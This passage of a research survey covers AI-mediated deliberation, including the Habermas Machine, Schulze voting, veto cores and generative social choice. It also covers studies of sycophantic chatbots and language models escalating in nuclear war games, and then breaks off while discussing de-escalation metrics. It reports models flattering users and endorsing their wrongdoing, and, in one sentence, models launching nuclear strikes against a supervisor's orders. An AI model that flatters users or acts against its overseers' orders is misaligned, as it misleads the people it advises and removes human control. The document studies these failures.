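Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. The researchers fine-tuned the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and trained the second on earlier participants' rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, attributes most of the system's success to the simulated election in steps 3 and 4. The trained Chinchilla models also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only prompted.

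### A worked vote

The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. Suppose the model has drafted three statements about the voting age:

- A: Lower it to 16 for all elections.
- B: Lower it to 16 for local elections, then review the results.
- C: Keep it at 18.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
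| Cara | B | A | C |
| Dev | C | B | A |
| Eve | C | B | A |

Cara, Dev and Eve prefer B to A, so B beats A by three votes to two. Ann, Ben and Cara prefer B to C, so B also beats C by three to two. B wins, although only Cara ranks it first. Counting only first choices would have put B last, with A and C tied for first.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. In a group of nine, A might beat B by 7 to 2, B beat C by 6 to 3, and C beat A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. A's chain to C runs through B and has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct victory has a strength of 7 and B's chain back to A, through C, has a strength of 5, so A wins.

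Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because it keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. If the model wrote five versions of B, a count of first choices might divide B's supporters among them. With the Schulze method, the extra versions make no difference as long as each member ranks them all the same way against the other drafts.

### What the 2024 experiments found

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator. These mediators received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer (126 words versus 105), and length influenced the ratings, but members still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers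 controlled for length. Neither the AI nor the human mediators could revise their statements in response to criticism. As in the jersey dispute, the human mediators weren't professionals.

A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel found no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's summary describes the AI's statements as more "informative, clear, and unbiased," and these results mean that "unbiased" needs some qualification.

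The round of criticism improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version 64 to 68% of the time, depending on the set of groups. To test whether they favored it just because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some of the revised statements ignored the criticisms. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms.

#### Did people's views converge?

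The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other. A group split 80 to 20 scores 60. After using the Habermas Machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average change amounts to one person switching sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants reported no change in their own view after 60.3% of rounds.

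In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and agreement didn't rise. But views also converged when groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's. The benefit therefore seems to come from having a shared statement to consider, whoever writes it.

#### Did the minority count?

Views moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

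To see whose opinions shaped the statements, the researchers used a program that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree." They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, and the criticisms raised this to 0.36 in the revised ones.

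These are averages, so some minorities may have had much less influence. The line is also a rough measure, because an opinion's position on it correlated at 0.64 with the member's own rating of the issue.

#### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For the final experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. In April and May 2023, they spent three one-hour sessions discussing nine questions in small groups. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them:

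| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit didn't change. This assembly did not hear from experts, as real citizens' assemblies do. Every group used the Habermas Machine, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary discussion would have changed as many minds.

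### Giving minorities a veto

Suppose Cara now ranks A first and B second. A then beats each of the other two statements by three votes to two and wins, even though Dev and Eve rank it last. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that a rule that allows this is a poor way to find common ground. The finding that minorities had extra weight on average does not mean that Dev and Eve are protected in this case.

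They propose a standard based on the economist Hervé Moulin's work from 1981, the proportional veto core. It lets a group of members block a statement if

- share of the statements that everyone in the group prefers to it > 1 − the group's share of the members

Dev and Eve are 40% of the members, and both prefer B and C to A. They can block A because B and C are 67% of the statements, which is more than the 60% of members outside their group. Ann, Ben and Cara can block C in the same way. No group can block B, so B is the only statement that counts as common ground.

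A group of 20 can find such a statement simply by starting with 21 and having each member in turn strike out the remaining one they like least. No subset of the members can block the statement that is left.

Chooi and colleagues also measure how far a statement falls short, as the amount the threshold would have to rise before nobody could block it. For A, this is 67 − 60, or about 7 percentage points. They tested several rules on simulated electorates, in which GPT-5-mini played 100 people with different backgrounds. On abortion, the statements that the Schulze method picked fell short by 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.1 for a veto-based rule and 6.1 for a statement picked at random. On the other five topics, the Schulze method's average was 0.3 to 0.4 points. Since its statements rarely fell far short, the main reason to prefer a veto is that it protects the minority in each group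 that votes.

The simulations also show the danger of skipping the vote. When a GPT model read 20 statements from a mixed electorate and wrote its own compromise on abortion, the result fell short by only 0.6 points. With an all-conservative electorate, it fell short by 23 points, compared with 17.5 for a random choice among the voters' statements. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced its shortfall to 10.7 points. The researchers had expected trouble because developers tune models to suit the general public. On the other five topics, though, the model's compromises for conservatives beat a random choice.

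### Several statements instead of one

On some issues, any single statement will either leave people out or say very little. In *generative social choice*, a model instead writes a small set of statements, called a slate, that can contradict each other but together represent the whole group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach, along with a guarantee about who gets represented.

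If 100 people are to share five statements, any 20 who think alike are numerous enough to deserve one, and the guarantee is that the slate won't leave them out. The process assigns each person to one statement, with 20 people per statement. The guarantee fails if 20 or more people would all give some other statement at least a certain rating, such as "excellent," while all of them rate their assigned statements below that level.

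The method builds the slate one statement at a time. It searches for the statement that most satisfies some group of 20 people, scoring each statement by the least satisfied person in the group. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the remaining 80. If 60 people all wanted to lower the voting age and 40 all wanted to keep it, three of the five statements would represent the first group and two the second.

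The proof assumes a model that predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, though they put pairs of ratings in the right order 87% of the time.

In August 2024, the researchers surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and generated five statements from their answers. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. They then showed the statements to another 100 people and assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

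| | Full method | GPT-4o writing five statements directly |
|---|---|---|
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group whose members all gave one of the other slate's statements at least a certain rating and all rated their assigned statements below it | 5 | 9 |

Breaking the guarantee would have required a group of 20, so neither slate failed this test. The full method was only slightly better than a single request to GPT-4o, but it defines failure in a way people can check. Fish and colleagues suggest that participants also vote on each other's statements, and that organizers reject the slate if one of those statements reveals a neglected group.

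*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantee to models that make mistakes. The guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. The paper's method also limits the slate's total length. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, giving each opinion a sentence of equal length would make them look equally popular, so the method gives the nine people's opinion 90% of the words. It represented people better than four simpler methods did on drug reviews and proposals for improving a city.

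The Habermas Machine had no comparable guarantee when *Science* published it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method at that time with provable guarantees of representation. The veto core has since provided one for single statements. The two approaches also have different uses. A city council can learn from a slate what its residents think and how many hold each view, but the council still has to choose.

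### Can a bland statement win?

The easiest way to write a statement everyone accepts is to say very little. The scoring guide for *Agora* (2026), a system for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example of "the wage should be fair," which may be popular but is too vague to be useful. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that seeking endorsement from a very large group could produce short, bland statements. The original experiments produced informative statements, but the groups had at most five people.

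The best evidence on this with newer models comes from *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user and then joins discussions on the user's behalf. The agents write opinions, propose statements and rank them, and the website uses the Schulze method to pick a winner. For ten of these discussions, the researchers compared the winners with statements from nine other methods. Two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each agent's user would prefer a statement to a plain draft by Gemini 3 Flash, and rated the statement's specificity from 1 to 5. Their figures are given in that order.

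| Method | Preferred to the plain draft | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and vote | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Plain draft | – | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can represent the group or be specific enough to act on, but not both. The winning statements were vague, as their score of 2 means they gave a direction without details. But the two model judges differed on how much support a specific statement would lose. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that most users would reject it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted that it would be nearly as popular as the winner. No users rated the statements, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

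For large groups, Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 online tables of ten, and the system would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at every level. The researchers call for testing this in real settings. Tests could check whether the process excludes the views of scattered minorities, since an opinion held by three people at every table could lose at every table and never reach the next stage.

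### Agreement without conversation

Members of a Habermas Machine group deal only with the machine, much as parties deal with a mediator in private sessions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues think people may be more honest this way because nobody is there to judge them. They concede that it gives members little chance to build the trust or empathy they may need if they later have to carry out a plan together. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a response to the 2024 study, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a debate.

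The experiments included no groups that talked, so they can't settle the matter. The closest comparison was with people who read and rated each other's opinions without asking questions or replying. In surveys, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported feeling pressured to adopt one.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects to measuring success by how highly people rank a statement, because a high ranking shows that they are satisfied with it, whereas the purpose of deliberation is to improve how they think about the issue. The paper suggests testing whether members have combined their different perspectives or merely received a text they can tolerate. In the 2024 study, participants said after two-thirds of rounds that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. This is some evidence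 of more than tolerance, but it doesn't show that they understood the other side's reasons.

Habermolt involves people even less, since users may not know that a discussion is taking place. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity to each other of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. Agreement among such agents may partly reflect the tendencies of the models that run them.

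People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that, in a study of 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. DeepMind's participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but they were paid volunteers. If skeptics stay away from a real assembly, its statement will reflect common ground only among the people who attended.

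### From a text to a decision

Participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, because no policy depended on it. Although 85% of the assembly ended up in favor of a higher minimum wage, that didn't mean they agreed on the amount or on who should pay for it.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that the statements are proposals for further discussion and were never meant to be binding. A statement can also record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives a later negotiation its agenda. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a criticism by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself didn't think debate should be organized to produce consensus. The ability to report disagreement partly answers this criticism, because the system doesn't have to force a consensus. But the Habermas Machine's training rewarded endorsement, so it encouraged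 statements that reported disagreement only if members liked them.

Real stakes would also give people a reason to misstate their views, and the system assumes that members write what they believe. A member who wants the voting age lowered only for local elections might demand the vote at 14, hoping to pull the compromise closer to their real view. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that the effects of such tactics are hard to predict and that people could learn to exploit the system with practice. A trial in which an assembly's statement decided how to spend a real budget would show how often this happens and whether people still support the statement once someone has to pay for it.

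### Who frames the issue

Voting can only select from the available drafts. In the 2024 study, a version of Chinchilla wrote most of the questions, which the researchers then reviewed, and all of the AI's statements. The system had a rule against exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts varied.

The researchers checked for political slant and found no significant link between the lean of the statements and the direction opinions moved. But their check rated every statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree," so it wouldn't detect a draft that treated the voting age as a question of maturity when some members saw it as a question of rights. A drafter with an agenda could use this kind of framing to slant a statement undetected.

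The model that predicts the members' rankings can also be unfair. If its predictions are less accurate for people who write in dialect or struggle to express themselves, those people's views will have less influence on which drafts are kept. The members' own vote only partly corrects this, because most of the drafts have already been eliminated by then.

These problems probably get worse as groups grow. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models' summaries of 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on AI represented people who thought they held minority views. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), the study showed that such summaries consistently underrepresent minority views and depend on the order in which the model receives the opinions. Minorities fared better in the Habermas Machine's groups of five, where each dissenter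 could criticize the draft and the revision had to incorporate only a few comments.

Members could have more control over the framing. Habermolt lets agents add a statement when an important position seems to be missing, and an assembly could let its members do the same. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest letting members see and correct the system's predictions of their votes. Both measures take more of the members' time, which the system was meant to save.

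## Whether models calm or inflame conflicts by default

AI mediators and the Habermas Machine have instructions to bring people together. A chatbot usually has no such instructions when one person in a quarrel tells it what happened, and neither does a model playing a national leader in a war game. Researchers have tested how models behave in both situations.

### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. They measured the share of responses that explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, excluding responses that took no clear position.

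| Material | Models' endorsement rate | People's endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice on personal and social matters | about 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature | 47% | – |

The study's headline finding is that models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be the average of three differences of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, and the 87% in the table depends on reading them as percentage points. If the 48% for personal advice were a relative increase instead, the models' rate would be about 58%.

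The Reddit comparison makes the models look worse than it should, because the researchers picked only posts where the community had voted against the poster. The human approval rate was therefore zero by design, and any disagreement with the community counted as excessive approval. Still, a model that sides with the user in half of such cases often fails to warn people who have behaved badly.

To test whether this affects people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma taken from Reddit and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving model for eight rounds. The approving model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Participants then rated how right they had been and how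 willing they were to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their behavior. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the approving AI, on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, "human" or "AI" label | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
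| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor telling people that it came from an AI significantly changed these effects. The study's 2025 preprint had already reported the drop in willingness to make amends.

The ratings in the table measure opinions and intentions. The closest measure of behavior was a letter participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of participants who had heard disapproval apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had heard approval. The gap is large, but writing a letter for an experiment is easier than apologizing in person. The study doesn't report whether anyone in the live-chat experiment later made up with the other person.

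The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so they can't separate the harm done by an approving model from the good done by a disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments are also evidence that advice from a model can soften someone's position, since people were more willing to make amends after a model disagreed with them than after one agreed.

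One possible reason is that the approving replies were much less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Participants nevertheless rated these replies higher in quality, trusted the approving model more and were more willing to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair." A developer that trains a model on users' ratings therefore has little reason to make it disagree with them.

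Too much affirmation may also have hardened positions in Bergen and Kraus's preparation study, where students became more attached to the disputed issues.

### Clients who consult a chatbot before their lawyer

In a legal dispute, a client who becomes more certain of being right may become harder to satisfy. Suppose a woman sues for $100,000, both sides think she has a 50% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. Going to trial is worth $40,000 to her, so that is her reservation price. The defendant expects a trial to cost $60,000, so any settlement between $40,000 and $60,000 suits both. If a chatbot persuades her that her chance is 75%, even though nothing about the case has changed, her reservation price rises to $65,000 and the zone of possible agreement disappears.

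In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (November 2026), attorneys complain that using AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, introduces wrong or irrelevant case law, and makes clients second-guess their lawyers more often. In *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, Robert (2026) reports that more clients now turn to AI for legal guidance before they start working with a lawyer.

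In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, Davies (2026) describes clients who send their lawyers 20 pages of AI research when they have one question. A chatbot might cite a promising ruling from Tennessee to someone charged in Kansas. It might tell a business owner which clause covers a late shipment without asking what she said to the supplier when she learned of the delay. Davies cites a survey for the legal-software company Clio in which nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer.

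None of these accounts compares settlement rates between clients who used AI and those who didn't. Lawyers also see a biased sample. Someone who drops a hopeless claim after asking a chatbot never reaches a lawyer's office, and lawyers have no reason to complain about a client whose chatbot suggested a sensible figure. Lawyers may also resent chatbots as a rival source of advice.

Even if the lawyers are right, flattery may not be the main cause. Several of their complaints are about errors and missing facts, which could mislead a client in either direction. Davies cites a study in which three research tools built for lawyers gave incorrect or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. If the errors tended to favor the client, flattery would explain why, but nobody in these accounts measured whether they do.

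### Models in command of nuclear powers

Research on language models in simulated wars expanded after Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had five models run fictional countries, with actions ranging from messages and trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, while another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model showed some initial escalation, but peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones and extreme violence was rare. It also describes a 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk.

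In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced what it intended to do, and privately chose what it would really do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne had scored for severity. The models saw the actions' descriptions but not their scores.

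| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic and economic pressure, then conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, a demonstration explosion, a nuclear threat |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 to 950 | Wider nuclear strikes and threats to destroy cities |
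| 1,000 | All-out nuclear war |

In 95% of games, at least one side chose an action scored at 450 or higher. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but two of these actions only threaten cities, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. Such actions were also a small part of play. Of the models' roughly 650 moves, only 28 were at this level and had a further turn after them.

The next table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

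| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | All-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, one of which was to stop fighting and propose a ceasefire. The most conciliatory action the models took was a return to pre-crisis positions, in 6.9% of moves. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, though. After one side made a move at the nuclear level (125 or higher), the other lowered its own level 25% of the time. It also did so after 27% of explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that".

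Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most, while Claude's and Gemini's average scores barely changed. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175, and it lost all four games it played against other models. With a limit of 12 to 20 turns, its median peak rose to 900 and it won six of eight. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and ordered a tactical nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat."

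GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war, but accidents turned two of its choices into all-out war. Payne's software gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. In the third case of all-out war, Gemini chose it. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, argues that the accident rule deserves more scrutiny than the news coverage gave it. Three cases are too few to infer much from the ratio of accidents to choices.

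### What the rules reward

Payne's games favored the side that escalated more. After each turn, the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap. For example, a side that launched a tactical strike (450 points) gained ground against one that fought an all-out conventional war (100), and a side that made a minor pullback (−25) lost ground to one that attacked (80). A lead of five points won the game outright, and at a deadline the side with more territory won. Escalation damaged both sides' forces, but the score did not reward a negotiated peace.

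Another rule gave the models a reason to use nuclear weapons. Threats against cities scored 350, the same as ordinary nuclear threats, until one side had taken an action at the tactical level. A threat to destroy a capital therefore gained little territory until the war had turned nuclear.

The wording of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, backing down would make allies defect. In another, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In a third, leaders were told that defeat meant the end of their nation's independence and that "all options must be considered." The last two scenarios also had deadlines, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding partly to the higher stakes. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of stakes and deadlines. A deadline also removes the main reason for restraint, because nobody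 can retaliate after the last turn.

The rules don't explain everything, because the models also had different tendencies, which the game could strengthen or suppress. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the scenario about wavering allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16 turns.

League and Dawson (2026) found in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that changing the AI players' objective led to very different results. The players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute and could describe any move they liked instead of picking from a menu. When they set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

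League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, had blamed training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that their results can't settle the matter. But in the last version they changed only the order to win, which makes it hard to blame the training text alone.

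### Asking without a game

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tests models without an opponent or a score. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each model answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order.

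The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, and most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other, in 58%.

A 1.9% rate of nuclear strikes per move looks far calmer than Payne's games, but a long game offers many chances to launch. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 moves counting both sides. If each move had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one. Differences in the opponent, scoring, scenarios or models could explain the rest of the gap.

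The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the prompt said the state's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

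An informal test of newer models found an even larger effect from country names. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the people near the battery were American, in 21 when they came from a fictional country and in 27 when they were Chinese. Playing the leader of the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, but playing the leader of China, it never struck the United States. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5. The blog post reports only 12 to 32 runs of each version, so its results justify a proper study more than they support conclusions about Claude.

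Using a model as referee adds another source of error. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) warns that a model deciding what happens after each move can escalate a conflict by itself. This could have affected the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. Payne avoided this problem by using fixed rules to calculate the outcomes of moves, though those rules favored escalation.

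### More aggressive than whom?

Most of these studies didn't have people play the same game, so they can't show whether the models were unusually aggressive. One exception is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which simulated a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses in that study could be more aggressive than those of national security experts and changed with the details of the scenario. Those models are now several generations old.

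Payne compares the models with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. That is a demanding standard for a game, since human players also know that nobody will die. League and Dawson point out that war games push human players towards action in a way that real crises don't. The fairest comparison would be with experts playing Payne's game under the same rules. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a crisis over Greenland, instead compares models' moves with those of real governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. The human decisions were therefore made outside a game, but the governments faced different facts and far higher stakes.

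### Different causes

Chatbots that take a user's side and models that escalate in war games probably do so for different reasons. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training for user satisfaction encourages flattery, and in a private chat the user is a party to the quarrel. Payne's war games had no user to please. Payne suggests that training on human ratings restrained GPT-5.2, because raters tend to reward diplomatic answers over aggressive ones, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this. If both explanations are right, the same kind of training makes models inflame personal quarrels but slows their escalation in war games.

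In both settings, the model gets one-sided information. The chatbot gets only the user's version of events, and the model in command gets a briefing that presents backing down as a disaster. A model that accepts whatever account it receives would do badly in both. Fitoussi's results don't fit this explanation well, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved very differently as leader of China and as leader of the United States, even though it received the same wording in both roles.

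A developer who fixes one of these problems may not fix the other. A model trained to question its users might still launch missiles in a game that rewards it for doing so, and a model that is cautious in a simulated nuclear crisis might still tell a user that they have nothing to apologize for.

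## Measuring and training de-escalation

To train a model to calm conflicts, developers first need a way to measure whether a conflict has calmed down. The deal rate is inadequate because people can stay hostile after they settle. Researchers have tried several other measures, but the same reply can score well on one and badly on another.

### Five ways to score the same reply

Suppose Luis keeps parking his van across a driveway he shares with Dana, and she threatens to have it towed. An AI mediator in their chat tells Dana she has been very patient and asks Luis to park on the street starting tomorrow, so that they can both put this behind them. Luis writes, "Fine." Dana writes, "Thank you, that's all I wanted."

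The mediator never asked why Luis parks in the driveway. Luis is an electrician, and thieves have twice broken into his van on the street. Two days later the van is back, and Dana calls a tow truck.

| Measure | Result here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reached | Yes | Whether both sides can keep to it |
| Emotion in the next message | Calmer | Anger that people hide or that returns later |
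| Stance over the rest of the talk | Unclear, as Luis says only "Fine" | Politeness put on for the mediator |
| Ratings by observers | Probably good for tone | Facts that nobody mentioned |
| Behavior afterwards | The van returns and Dana has it towed | Which part of the talk made the difference |

If the mediator had asked Luis for his reasons, his next message might have been angrier, and the chat might have ended without an agreement. But Dana would have learned about the thefts, and the two might have found an arrangement that lasted.

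Emotion is still worth tracking. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) reports that emotional expressions help predict how human disputes turn out, and confirms earlier findings that anger drives escalation. A drop in negative emotion was the clearest effect of Hale and Gratch's AI mediator. However, it is hard to work out what caused a change in emotion from one message to the next.

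*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examines 721,020 pairs of messages, each made up of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. After an apology, the odds that the user's next message was hostile were about 1.6 to 2.2 times as high, depending on the method used to detect hostility. Yet models received less hostility overall if they apologized more often. Assistants tend to apologize when something has gone wrong, so users may be angry about the original problem rather than the apology. A developer who rewarded models simply for calm next messages might teach them to stop apologizing.

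### CC-Mediation and the theory behind it

In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use 1,661 English dialogues of about ten turns each between people from different countries. All the speakers are simulated, mostly by GPT-4o-mini, and the scenarios draw on differences recorded in the World Values Survey. At a chosen turn, a hidden instruction makes one speaker start a conflict over values. The researchers then insert a message from a mediator and track a speaker's stance through the rest of the conversation.

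Lee and colleagues score the speakers using the Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity, which Milton Bennett proposed in 1986. The model has six stages, and the conflicts always start from one of the lowest three. Each of those three calls for a different response from the mediator.

| Score | Stage | Attitude to cultural difference | Mediator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Denial | Doesn't notice it | Raise it gently, through curiosity |
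| 1 | Defense | Sees it as "us" against "them" | Stress shared concerns |
| 2 | Minimization | Assumes everyone is basically the same | Show that the speaker's own habits aren't universal |
| 3 | Acceptance | Regards other ways as equally valid | – |
| 4 | Adaptation | Can argue from within the other culture | – |
| 5 | Integration | Moves easily between several cultures | – |

A message that helps at one stage can do harm at another. Asking what two people have in common may calm a speaker at the Defense stage, but it would reinforce the belief of a speaker at the Minimization stage that the differences don't matter.

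In one dialogue, Kelly, an American, wants to give a friend champagne, while Omar, from Mongolia, prefers a cashmere scarf. At turn 8 Omar says he sees no meaningful differences, which counts as Denial. Without a mediator, he ends the dialogue refusing to change his mind. In the other version, a mediator asks what each gift means to them, and Omar explains how the scarf honors his heritage, which counts as Acceptance. They still haven't agreed on a gift, so a deal rate would not have measured the change.

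The example also shows that such progress can be artificial. Omar had suggested a traditional Mongolian gift in his first message, before the hidden instruction took effect, and the mediator brought him back to roughly that position.

#### Area under the curve

At each turn, a language model estimates how likely the speaker is to be at each stage. The first measure, *trajectory AUC* (area under the curve), defines progress at each turn as the most likely stage minus the stage before the mediator spoke. The score is the area under a plot of this progress over the remaining conversation, whose length is set to 1.

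For example, Mei and Jonas both start at Defense (1) and finish four turns later at Acceptance (3), but only Mei makes steady progress.

| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | AUC |
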